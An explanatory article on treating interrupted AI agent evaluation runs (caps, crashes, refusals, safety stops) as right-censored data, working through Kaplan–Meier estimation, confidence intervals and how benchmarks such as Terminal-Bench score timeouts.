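# Treating interrupted AI evaluation runs as censored data with survival analysis

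## What is known about a run that was cut short

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, such as the time until a patient relapses or a machine part breaks. It needs its own methods because studies usually end before every event has happened. If a medical study closes while some patients are still well, the doctors know only that those patients had not relapsed by the closing date. People who test AI agents have a similar problem. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Testers give the agent a task and a budget and count how often it succeeds. But sometimes the budget runs out, the machine crashes or a safety filter stops the run, and the testers don't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

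### Runs, caps and early stops

A *run* is one attempt by an agent or an attacker at one task, from the start to success, final failure or interruption. *Time* means the effort spent in the run. It can be measured in steps, tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), attempts or hours, as long as each analysis uses only one unit. The choice matters because a slow server adds hours to a run without adding steps. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can track both working time and clock time. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives each run 10 minutes of working time, with 30 minutes of clock time as a backstop.

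A limit of this sort, set before the run starts, is a *cap*. An *early stop* happens when a crash, a safety trigger or a person interrupts the run before it reaches the cap. UK AISI's *Running Evals* likewise lists limits on time, messages, tokens and cost under a separate heading from runtime errors and crashes. UK AISI also offers a setting that fails a run as soon as the model refuses a request.

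*Morpheus.AI* (2026) tested agents that build computer models of living tissue and capped each run at four hours. When the infrastructure broke a run, the researchers restarted it with an empty workspace and the full four hours. When a run hit the cap, they counted the timeout as its result. Only 4 of the 225 runs with the larger of their two models hit the cap, so it hardly mattered for those runs. It could matter a great deal with harder tasks or a tighter budget.

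A run is *right-censored* when we know only that it had not succeeded by the time it stopped. The term includes "right" because the success, if there is one, lies to the right of that point on a timeline. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, lists three ways this happens to patients, and each has a rough counterpart among agents. The study may close before the patient relapses, much as a run may reach its cap before the agent succeeds. The clinic may lose touch with the patient, much as a run may crash. Or some other event may make further follow-up impossible, as a safety stop perhaps does for an agent.

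### The time to success, in symbols

Let T be the time at which a run would succeed if nothing interrupted it. If it would never succeed, T = ∞. Let C be the stopping time, meaning the cap or an early stop, whichever comes sooner. Each run then leaves behind two pieces of information, an observed time and a flag for which of the two came first:

observed time = min(T, C)

Δ = 1 if T ≤ C (success seen), Δ = 0 if T > C (right-censored)

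The observed time equals T when Δ = 1 and is only a lower bound on T when Δ = 0. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) use this notation for AI agents in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*. They count T in interactions, use an outside check such as a unit test to determine when the agent has succeeded, and set T to infinity if it never does. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) use nearly the same notation for language model answers in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, where T is the time at which an answer ends, right or wrong, and C is a token cap.

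Because the flag uses "≤", a run that succeeds on its last permitted step counts as a success. Jiang and colleagues could not follow this rule because their records did not distinguish an answer that ended exactly at the cap from one that the cap cut off, so they count both as censored. This will rarely make a difference when the cap is thousands of tokens, but it might when the cap is ten attempts.

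Two curves describe how T varies from run to run. The *success curve* is the probability that a run has succeeded by time t, and the *survival function* is the probability that it has not:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t)

The classic event in survival analysis is death, but here the event is success, so a run "survives" as long as it has not yet solved the task. The survival function S starts at 1 and falls as runs succeed. If some runs would never succeed however long they went on, S levels off above 0 and F levels off below 1.

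The third quantity is the *hazard*, the chance of success at time t among runs still going and not yet successful. With time in steps,

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

With time in hours, the hazard becomes a rate, the chance of success in the next brief interval divided by the length of that interval. It applies to the *at-risk set*, the runs that just before time t are still under observation and have not succeeded. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a hazard per agent step in this way for an unwanted event, the agent's first "claim", which is an action that ends the episode. Runs that reach step 20 without a claim are right-censored there.

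Hazard and survival are two descriptions of one thing. To be without success after t steps, a run has to get past every one of those steps without success, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at every step. The probability that a run has not succeeded by step 100 is S(100) = 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that it has succeeded, F(100), is therefore about 0.63, even though the hazards over those 100 steps add up to 1.

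### Ten invented runs

The following data are invented. One agent makes ten runs, each with a cap of 100 steps.

| Run | Observed time (steps) | How it ended | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | success | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | crash | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | success | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | safety stop | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | crash | 0 |
| 6 | 35 | success | 1 |
| 7 | 40 | safety stop | 0 |
| 8 | 60 | success | 1 |
| 9 | 100 | cap | 0 |
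| 10 | 100 | cap | 0 |

The simplest score for this agent counts every unfinished run as a failure, which gives 4/10 = 0.40. This treats unknown outcomes as known failures. Run 2, for example, crashed at step 15. Runs 3, 6 and 8 had not succeeded by that step either, but all three went on to solve the task. If the crash had hit one of them instead, that run would also have been counted as a failure.

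The other common score drops the four early stops and keeps the six runs that either succeeded or used their whole budget, which gives 4/6 = 0.67. This discards evidence about how hard the task is, because the four dropped runs ran for 15, 25, 30 and 40 steps without success, 110 steps in all.

Dropping interrupted runs also biases the sample, even when crashes are unrelated to how a run is going. A run that succeeds at step 12 can crash only during those 12 steps, while a run that would never succeed can crash at any of its 100 steps. Crashes therefore remove runs that would never succeed more often than runs that succeed quickly, and the remaining runs look better than the full set.

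The success rate by step 100 for these ten runs is 0.40 if none of the four stopped runs would have succeeded and 0.80 if all of them would have. Reporting 0.67 assumes that two thirds of them would have succeeded, the same share as among the other six. But one of the successes in that share came at step 12, and all four stopped runs had already passed step 12 without succeeding. They also had fewer steps left than a fresh run has.

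Both mistakes are much older than AI agents. In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier worked through a case with 1,100 items on test. A first batch of 100 had been running for two years, and 15 were still alive. A second batch of 1,000 had been running for only one year when observation ended, and 250 were still alive. Dropping those 250 gives a two-year survival rate of 15/850, or under 2%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result", since the first batch alone gives 15%. This makes death look more common than it is, just as the score of 0.67 makes success look more common than it is. The opposite error also occurs in medicine. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* explains that the survival estimate is too high if a statistician assumes that patients who were alive when last seen stayed alive to the end of the study. For agents,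 survival means not yet having succeeded, so a survival estimate that is too high gives a success rate that is too low, as with 0.40.

Lotan and colleagues face the same two errors when they predict an upper bound on the number of interactions a task will need. Their bounds would be too high if they counted every censored run as exceeding the bound, and too low if they ignored the censored runs that would have exceeded it had they continued.

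Kaplan and Meier estimated S(t) using each item for as long as it was observed, without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. They had worked on the problem separately in the early 1950s, as graduate students at Princeton, and merged their two manuscripts on the advice of the journal's editor. They acknowledge that Böhmer had proposed the estimate in 1912 and that later writers had lost sight of it. Their examples, such as a vacuum tube whose test ends because somebody needs the equipment for another purpose, apply to AI testing with little change. They call an interruption a "loss" and distinguish accidental losses, which roughly correspond to early stops, from controlled losses, which roughly correspond to caps. They usually assume that the time of loss is independent of the lifetime, but warn that in practice this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

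### What is missing depends on the question

Whether the two capped runs should count as failures, as assumed so far, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is how often the agent succeeds within 100 steps, runs 9 and 10 are complete observations because they used all 100 steps without succeeding. Only the four early stops are incomplete. If the question is how often the agent would eventually succeed with no step limit, the capped runs are incomplete too, because either might have succeeded at step 101 or step 5,000.

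The same goes for shorter budgets. When the measure is success within 20 steps, even a run that a safety filter stopped at step 25 is a plain failure, because it had already used its 20 steps.

| Question | Known successes | Known failures | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 20 steps, F(20) | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Success within 50 steps, F(50) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Success within 100 steps, F(100) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
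| Success eventually | 4 | 0 | 6 |

*E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, tells researchers to begin by defining the "estimand", a precise description of what they want to estimate. Missing data are then data that would have been meaningful for that estimand but that nobody collected. By the same logic, someone who asks how often the agent succeeds with its safety filter in force could count the two safety stops as real endings rather than missing data.

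Jiang and colleagues asked a small language model for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97, and allowed it 4,096 tokens. In one attempt, the model was trying small primes one after another and had reached 43 when it hit the limit. It failed to answer within 4,096 tokens, but nobody can tell from the record whether it would have reached 97 a little later or passed over it because of an arithmetic error, as it did in another attempt.

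The right question depends on who is asking. A firm that will never pay for more than 100 steps per task needs only F(100). Someone worried about an attacker with a far larger budget cares about what happens after step 100, where these ten runs contain no observations. For such cases, Kaplan and Meier advised staying within the range of the test. If half of a sample dies on the first day and the other half is still alive after 1,000 days, they recommended reporting the share that survives 1,000 days rather than the share that survives forever.

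### Model outputs cut off at the context limit

Caps can also differ from run to run, and then a capped run may have stopped too early to settle even a question about a modest budget. Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, studies a simple case. A language model's prompt and output share a context window with a fixed number of tokens, so a longer prompt leaves less room for output. If the window fills before the model finishes, the output is cut off, and we know only that its full length would exceed what was generated. "Success" here means that the output came to its natural end.

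Nagpal took complete chatbot conversations and cut them artificially, so that he could compare estimates with a true value. He used the last reply in each conversation as the output and everything before it as the prompt, with a window of 512 tokens for both. He then estimated the share of replies shorter than 256 tokens in three ways, on the data set's existing training and test splits. The true share is 0.491 in both splits.

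| Treatment of cut-off replies | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as ending at the limit | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Drop them | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Dropping cut-off replies and counting them as ending at the limit both make short replies look more common than they are. Both therefore underestimate length, and dropping does worse. A 512-token window can distort an estimate about 256 tokens because the prompt uses up part of the window. After a 400-token prompt, only 112 tokens are left, so a long reply is cut off at 112 and counted as a short one. If every reply had 512 tokens to itself, any cut-off reply would be longer than 256, and counting it at the limit would not distort this estimate.

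The same problem arises in using the ten invented runs to estimate how many steps the agent needs. The four successful runs took 31.75 steps on average. Including the other six as if they had succeeded when they stopped raises the average to 43.7, which is still too low because each of them would have needed more steps to succeed, if it would have succeeded at all.

The Kaplan–Meier estimates in Nagpal's test are much closer to the true values, though both are slightly too low. They depend on the assumption that the cut-off point is unrelated to how long the reply would have been. The prompt's length sets the cut-off, so this assumption holds only if long prompts do not tend to get unusually long or short replies, which Nagpal does not check.

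## How current benchmarks count timeouts, crashes and refusals

Nagpal could check his estimates because he had shortened the replies himself and still had the full versions. People who run benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing AI agents, have no full version of a run that crashed or timed out. They still have to record a result for it, and what they record varies by benchmark.

### Interrupted runs in Terminal-Bench

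Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Each task has its own time limit, and its tests run after the agent stops. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 of the tasks, fixed them and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran 19 agents on both versions. Each agent combines a language model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

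One study of why runs failed included runs that passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. It excluded the roughly 27% of runs that ended in an infrastructure failure, such as a login error, a lost connection to the model's provider or a crash of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which the agent works).

If an agent passes half of the runs that remain after 27% are removed, its pass rate over all runs could in principle lie anywhere between 36.5% and 63.5%. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because many of these failures have nothing to do with the task. A login error stops a run before the agent has done anything, so removing the run loses no evidence. A sandbox crash halfway through is more like run 2 in the invented data, which had already spent 15 steps without success. The 27% includes both kinds of failure. Infrastructure can also affect the runs that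 remain. Buchanan and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which infrastructure settings alone shifted coding scores.

Timeouts stayed in the data and account for over half of the failed runs. Their share ranges from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The harnesses ran different sets of models, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Timeouts were especially common when weaker models such as Qwen 3.5 9B ran in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness.

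Some timed-out runs still pass. When time runs out, the tests run on whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs graded this way passed. Presumably the agent had solved the task and was still checking its work. For survival analysis, such a run has Δ = 1, but we know only that its success time T came before the limit, because the tests run only once, at the end.

### Up to 32 times the time limit

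To see how much the limits mattered, Buchanan and colleagues reran some of the agents with up to 32 times the usual time for each task. The cost kept them from rerunning all 19.

With the usual time limits, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in Terminus-2. The longer limits closed this gap, and for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini they reduced it from 30 points to 5. Most of the difference between the harnesses was therefore due to speed, and Terminus-2 could solve nearly as many tasks with enough time.

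If c is a task's usual time limit, the usual score estimates F(c) and the new score estimates F(32c). The usual rules count any run that first succeeds between c and 32c as a failure. The usual score misleads only readers who take the 20-point gap as a difference in the two agents' abilities. The runs with the longer limit were new rather than continuations of the old ones, so they show how many runs succeed with more time but not which of the timed-out runs would have succeeded.

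For six combinations of model and harness, Buchanan and colleagues also plotted coverage against the time allowed. Coverage is an estimate of the probability that at least one of several runs solves a task, so it is at least as high as the success rate of a single run. It rose with time and then levelled off, at a lower value for small open models such as Gemma 4 31B than for GPT 5.4. At the longest limit, few runs timed out, except with the Qwen 3.5 models. In most of the remaining failures, the agent had stopped by itself with a wrong answer, so a longer limit would not have changed the result.

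Buchanan and colleagues do not name the tasks that stayed unsolved. These tasks probably differed between agents, because each of the 28 repaired tasks was solved by at least one agent even within the usual limits. The lowest average pass rates across agents were 1.7% for make-doom-for-mips and 3.3% for train-fasttext.

Task contributors had set the time and memory limits in version 2.0 from their own usage, and some were tight even for a correct solution. Where a limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised it in version 2.1 to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests need. On one task, crack-7z-hash, they changed only the time and memory limits, and the average pass rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. Some of the rise could be chance, but it suggests that a few of the earlier failures came from the limits.

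More time helps less when an agent organises its work badly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, in which new tasks arrive while the agent is still busy with earlier ones. They describe their results on heavy workloads of 20 tasks as a lower bound because most of those runs reached the four-hour limit. When they made one agent take its tasks one at a time, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 28.6%. Raising the limit from four hours to ten recovered only 26% of that loss.

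### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam

How often runs reach a cap depends on the tasks as well as the agents. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks with a 90-minute cap. They scored each run from 0 to 1 and counted a task as solved at 0.95 or more, which 50 of the 782 runs achieved. They classified 660 of the 732 unsolved runs by cause. Of these, 518 (79%) hit the cap while the agent was still working, 124 (19%) ended because the agent stopped by itself, and the other 3% were harness errors.

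Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), uses professional tasks that experts contributed from their own past projects. It caps runs at five hours, and only 3.8% of runs reach the cap. The rate ranges from about 1% with lightweight harnesses to 5.7% with a harness called OpenClaw. The 3.8% is a share of all runs, whereas the 79% for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is a share of unresolved runs. At least 66% of all runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench hit its cap.

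How agents would perform with more time is much less certain on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench than on Agents' Last Exam. If every capped run had gone on to succeed, the average pass rate on Agents' Last Exam would rise by at most 3.8 points, while the rate on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench could rise from 6.4% to about 73%. The 73% figure is an upper bound, and a pass rate close to it is very unlikely.

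One reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues tuned their tasks by running one of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a 90-minute cap per task, until the tasks were hard but still solvable in principle. The cap is therefore part of what makes the tasks hard. Most failures in Agents' Last Exam seem to have other causes. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

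The time limit on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench may also have differed between models. Li and colleagues report that Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, which is inconsistent with a 90-minute limit.

Both benchmarks give credit for partial work. Li and colleagues divide each task into K subtasks, give each one a score r between 0 and 1 based on the state of the computer at the end of the run, and take a weighted average:

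R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

The weights w are equal by default. Runs that hit the cap had mean scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so most of them were far from finished. A right-censored record would contain only "90 minutes, no success" for each of these runs, whether the run had reached 0.02 or 0.94, although the second would probably have needed much less extra time. Partial scores therefore carry more information than censored times.

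However, a high score does not by itself mean that time was short. In 14 runs, the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75, apparently treating the task as finished. Seven models did this on the same task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. A low score can also mislead, because many tasks in Agents' Last Exam have a precondition, such as a file that opens without errors, and a run that fails it gets 0 whatever else it has achieved. An agent that runs out of time while writing its final file could lose all credit this way.

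### What each scoring rule assumes

A benchmark can apply different rules to different kinds of interruption. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents eight hours to make a scientific program run faster while keeping its results correct. The score is the share of running time saved, so a correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5. If a cloud machine or the connection to the model fails, the benchmark replaces the run with a new one. If the agent uses too much memory, it scores the run as it stands, and after a timeout it uses whatever result the tests give.

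The table gives an example of each common rule.

| Rule | Example | What it assumes about the missing outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | Liu and colleagues, for runs that the provider's safety system stopped | The run would have earned nothing |
| Exclude | Buchanan and colleagues, for infrastructure failures | The run would have succeeded as often as the runs that remain |
| Rerun until scored | Liu and colleagues, for infrastructure failures | The run had the same prospects as a new run that escapes interruption |
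| Continue from the saved state | Liu and colleagues, for some runs in an earlier version | The interruption did not change the agent's prospects |
| Grade what is there | Buchanan and colleagues, for timeouts | Further work would not have changed the result |

Grading the work at the time limit requires no assumption if the question is only whether a run succeeds within that limit, as with F(100) for the invented runs. But when a crash ends a run halfway, grading the unfinished work means guessing how the run would have turned out.

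For the ten invented runs, the first two rules give the scores of 0.40 and 0.67 from the previous section. Continuing the four stopped runs to step 100 would give the true share of successes for this set, provided the interruption did no damage. The effect of rerunning them is less obvious.

### Reruns and continuations

Rerunning looks safer than excluding because every task ends up with a score. But if evaluators repeat a run until one attempt escapes interruption, the scores come only from attempts that escaped, exactly as they do when evaluators throw the interrupted runs away. Let p be the share of runs that would succeed without interruptions. Let a be the probability that one of these runs escapes interruption, and b the same probability for a run that would fail. The expected share of successes among the scored runs is then

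p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Unless p is 0 or 1, this equals p only if a = b. Suppose that half of all runs would succeed at step 10, the other half would continue to step 100 without success, and each step carries a 1% risk of a crash. Then a = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and b = 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The scored runs would show a success rate of about 71% instead of 50%, even though the crashes are random. More reruns would reduce the random error in this estimate but not its bias.

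For the ten invented runs, rerunning the four that stopped early should on average bring the result back to about 0.67. The same problem could in principle affect *Morpheus.AI*, which also restarted broken runs.

In Accelerate Bench, reruns could bias results in either direction. An agent that works for longer may find a better speedup, in which case reruns would favour short runs with modest results. Liu and colleagues do guard against a different problem, evaluators repeating a run until they like the score. In the current version of the benchmark, they fix the replacement run in advance and use its result whatever it is.

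Interruptions were common enough for these rules to matter. In the earlier version, Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on each of 32 tasks, which gave 768 scored runs. Another 345 runs were interrupted, 215 of them because the connection to the model kept failing. The interrupted runs were 29% of the 1,195 runs in their accounts, close to the 27% in Terminal-Bench.

They filled some of the gaps by continuing the interrupted run from its saved session. For one model, Kimi K3, 16 of the 32 scored results came from continuations. This preserves the agent's earlier work and avoids the bias towards short runs, at least if every interrupted run gets the same chance to continue. But each continuation received a new eight-hour limit instead of the time remaining, so a run that crashed after five hours could go on until hour 13, and its result would no longer belong to F(8 hours). Such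 overruns seem to have been rare. In a set of 842 runs from an earlier stage of the work, 91 were continuations, and only 10 of these took more than eight hours when combined with the runs they continued. For run 5 in the invented data, which crashed at step 30, a continuation that keeps the original limit would get 70 more steps.

### Zeros from tests that never ran

Sometimes the results don't show a crash because it happened in the grading software instead of the agent. Zhu and colleagues found 153 scores of 0 in AOS-Bench from tests that never ran, which they identified by the lack of any line reporting a test result. This happened 50 times on one task, even though the reference solution passed its check. Some reference solutions installed a testing tool that the grader needed, but an agent had no reason to install it.

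Zhu and colleagues dropped all ten affected tasks, along with another whose grader could not work at all. They also discarded the scores from runs in which the tests had worked, because keeping them would have made the comparison between agents depend partly on luck. Removing the tasks changed the order of the agents on heavy workloads. Kimi-K3 moved from second place to fourth when agents were ranked by points lost compared with doing each task alone. The remaining tasks could not show how the agents would have done on the excluded ones.

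### Refusals and safety stops

Evaluators disagree most visibly about how to count runs that end because a model refuses or a safety system stops them. In Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three of the 32 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 after flagging their content as cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues scored all three as 0, which gives the agent 59.4% overall, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

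The choice of rule thus changes the score by about 6 points, compared with only about 1.5 points from scoring the same programs a second time. If Opus 5.5 had earned the maximum on all three tasks, its overall score would have been 68.8%, slightly above the 67.4% of the leading agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5. To match Sonnet 5.5, it would have needed to average about 0.85 on the three tasks, which means making the programs roughly seven times as fast.

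Switching to another model can also avoid the gap altogether. Claude Code normally passes a flagged request to another Claude model, which continues the session. This did not work in Accelerate Bench because the researchers' software sent every request to the model under test. Liu and colleagues estimate what a substitute model might have achieved by using Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks, which gives 65.2%.

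Other evaluators allow a substitute model. Liu and colleagues report that the testing company Vals AI publishes two results for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one that includes the substitute's work and one that counts the refused tasks as failures. Another company, Artificial Analysis, scores an attempt that a substitute completes like any other. That scoring makes sense for customers who will use the product with the substitute switched on, but it is less useful for measuring what the original model can do, since part of the score comes from a different model.

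Inspect's optional setting that fails a run at the first refusal corresponds to the score of 59.4%. In AOS-Bench, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues checked 1,345 runs and did not score the 36 that stopped before grading. Harness faults stopped 34 of these, and the other two were repeat runs in which Claude Opus 5 refused to continue.

Two runs out of 1,345 barely affect the score, but the rule would affect it a lot on tasks that models often refuse. A model that refused half of the tasks and solved the rest would score 100% if refusals were left out and 50% if they counted as failures.

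## Estimating the chance of success at each budget with Kaplan–Meier

Run 7 in the invented data ran for 40 steps before a safety filter stopped it. The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes the run for those 40 steps and leaves it out afterward. Even run 2, which crashed at step 15, helps estimate the chance of success in the first 15 steps.

### One conditional probability at a time

Kaplan and Meier introduced the idea with 1,100 items on test, a batch of 100 followed for two years and a batch of 1,000 followed for one. To survive two years, an item has to survive the first year and then the second. In the first year, 30 of the 100 items and 250 of the 1,000 survived, so the estimated chance of surviving that year is 280/1,100, or about 0.255. Of the 30 items followed into the second year, 15 survived it, which gives 0.50. The estimated chance of surviving both years is the product, about 0.127.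 The batch of 1,000 gives no information about the second year, but it makes the first-year estimate much more precise.

The same reasoning works for agents, one step at a time. S(t) is the product of (1 − h) over all steps up to t, so an evaluator only needs an estimate of the hazard h at each step. The natural choice is the share of at-risk runs that succeed at that step. Steps without a success have an estimated hazard of 0 and don't change the product. If d_j of the r_j runs at risk succeed at step t_j, the estimate is

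S(t) = product of (1 − d_j / r_j) over all success times t_j ≤ t

When a success and a crash fall on the same step, Kaplan and Meier treat the success as coming first, so the number of runs at risk at that step still includes the crashed run.

Suppose that all four early stops are right-censored. All ten runs are at risk at step 12, when one succeeds. Run 2 crashes at step 15, which leaves eight at risk when run 3 succeeds at step 20. Runs 4 and 5 stop before step 35, when five runs are still at risk. Run 7 stops at step 40, and three runs are at risk at step 60.

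| Step | At risk | Successes | Factor | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.7875 | 0.2125 |
| 35 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The estimated success rate by step 100 is 0.58. The curve changes only at the success times, so F(50) is 0.37, the same as F(35).

The factor of 2/3 at step 60 comes from the three runs still going, but the formula applies it to every run that had not succeeded by then, including the four that had stopped. This requires independent censoring, the assumption that runs stopped at time t had the same prospects as comparable runs that continued. Evaluators can sometimes ensure this, as Lotan and colleagues do by deciding at random whether to continue a run, with a probability that depends only on what they already know. Crashes and safety stops are not randomized, so evaluators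 cannot ensure independent censoring this way for them.

### What the estimate assumes about the four stopped runs

The formula never mentions what would have happened to the stopped runs, but it does imply a chance of success for each of them. For a run that stopped at step c without success, the chance of succeeding by step 100 is

1 − S(100) / S(c)

| Run | Stopped at step | S at that step | Implied chance of success by step 100 |
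|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.7875 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.7875 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

These chances add up to 1.8. Adding the 4 observed successes gives 5.8 successes in ten runs, which matches the estimate of 0.58. The encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* calls this property self-consistency and credits it to Efron.

The simpler scores of 0.40 and 0.67 each assign all four runs the same chance of success, whereas the Kaplan–Meier values are lower for runs that stopped later. However, the Kaplan–Meier values are based on very few runs. The 0.33 for run 7 comes from runs 8, 9 and 10, the only ones that went past step 40, and one of those three succeeded.

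Efron also described the estimator as a redistribute-to-the-right algorithm, which illustrates the same point with weights. Each run starts with a weight of 1. When a run stops early, the algorithm divides its weight equally among all the runs that lasted longer. Each of the eight runs after run 2 gets 1/8 of its weight, so the success of run 3 counts as 1.125 runs. After the algorithm does the same for the other three early stops, run 6 counts as 1.575 runs, and runs 8, 9 and 10 count as 2.1 each. The four successes then have a total weight of 1 + 1.125 + 1.575 + 2.1 = 5.8.

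The weights never fall with time, so runs that reach the cap count at least as much as any success. The estimate therefore can't exceed the score from dropping the early stops, which is 0.67 here. It also can't be lower than the score from counting them as failures, which is 0.40.

All of this treats the two safety stops like the two crashes, although an evaluator could count them as real endings instead.

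### How uncertain the estimate is

With ten runs, chance alone could move the result a long way. The usual measure of this is a formula that Greenwood published in 1926 for life tables and that Kaplan and Meier adapted:

variance of S(t) ≈ S(t)² × sum of d_j / (r_j × (r_j − d_j)) over all t_j ≤ t

Each success time adds one term for the uncertainty in its factor. For the ten runs, the terms are 1/90, 1/56, 1/20 and 1/6, which add up to 0.246. The variance of S(100) is therefore 0.42² × 0.246, or about 0.043, and the standard error is its square root, 0.21.

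Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for F(100) of 0.17 to 0.99. The same recipe gives an interval for F(12) that starts at −0.09, which is impossible for a probability. The log-log interval avoids this by working on the scale of log(−log S) and converting back. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use it for attacks on AI agents. Its limits for S(t) are S(t)^k and S(t)^(1/k), where

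k = exp(1.96 × √sum / |ln S(t)|)

and "sum" is the sum in Greenwood's formula. At step 100, k is about 3.06, so the limits for S are 0.07 and 0.75, and those for F are about 0.25 and 0.93.

The interval of 0.25 to 0.93 assumes independent censoring and is wide because there are few runs, so more runs would narrow it. The range of 0.40 to 0.80 between the worst and best case exists because four runs were stopped early, and it would disappear if they were continued to step 100. *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* gives an example with 138 liver patients, 88 of whom died during the study. Estimated survival at five years is 0.43, close to the 0.42 here, but the interval is only 0.34 to 0.52.

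Even the wide interval may be too narrow. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* warns that Greenwood's formula understates the variance in small samples. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* suggests Peto's alternative, which uses an effective sample size, meaning the number of uninterrupted runs that would be equally informative. This is the number of runs left after the latest success divided by S, or 2/0.42 ≈ 4.8. Greenwood's formula corresponds to an effective sample size of 5.6. By either method, the ten runs give about as much information about F(100) as five uninterrupted ones.

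### Why the end of the curve is unstable

Run 8's success at step 60 contributes 1/6 (about 0.167) to Greenwood's sum of 0.246, or over two thirds, because only three runs were still at risk. If run 8 had reached the cap without success instead, F(100) would fall from 0.58 to 0.37. The same change to run 1, which succeeded when all ten runs were at risk, would lower F(100) only to 0.44.

In the worst case, the last run at risk succeeds. Suppose that runs 9 and 10 had crashed at step 50. Run 8 would then be the only run still at risk at step 60, so the last factor would be 0 and the estimated success rate would be 100%, even though only four of the ten runs had succeeded. Greenwood's formula would not show how uncertain this estimate is, because its last term would divide by zero. A published curve should have the number of runs at risk printed below it, so that readers can see where it stops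 being reliable.

Greenwood's formula also fails when no run succeeds. The sum is then empty and the variance is 0, which would imply that the agent certainly cannot do the task. The malaria paper instead recommends an exact binomial interval from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/N), where N is the effective sample size. Ten full runs without a success give an upper limit of 0.31, which is much too high to be reassuring if the task is dangerous.

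Each of these intervals applies to only one budget. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* simulated 1,000 data sets of 200 observations each and drew the usual 95% limits around each estimated curve. The limits contained the whole true curve in only 38.8% of the data sets. A claim about the whole curve, such as "agent A's success rate stays within these limits at every budget", needs a simultaneous band, which is wider. One such band for the liver patients raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.99.

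### Median and restricted mean

Evaluators often want a single number for how long an agent needs. The *median* is the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or less. For the ten runs, that is step 60, where S drops from 0.63 to 0.42. The median of the four successful runs alone is 27.5 steps, but it leaves out runs that needed longer or never succeeded.

If the estimated success rate within the cap is below 50%, as is normal on hard benchmarks, S never reaches one half and there is no median. An evaluator can then report an earlier point on the curve, such as the step by which 20% of runs have succeeded (step 20 here). *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends a confidence interval for the median made up of all the times at which the interval for S includes 0.5. With the log-log limits for the ten runs, this interval starts at step 12 and has no upper end, because the upper limit for S is still 0.75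 at the cap. The data are therefore compatible with a median of 12 steps and with no median at all.

The ordinary mean is no help, because a run that never succeeds has T = ∞. The *restricted mean* replaces T with min(T, L) for some limit L. It equals the area under S up to L, so for L = 100 it is

12 × 1 + 8 × 0.90 + 15 × 0.7875 + 25 × 0.63 + 40 × 0.42 ≈ 63.6 steps

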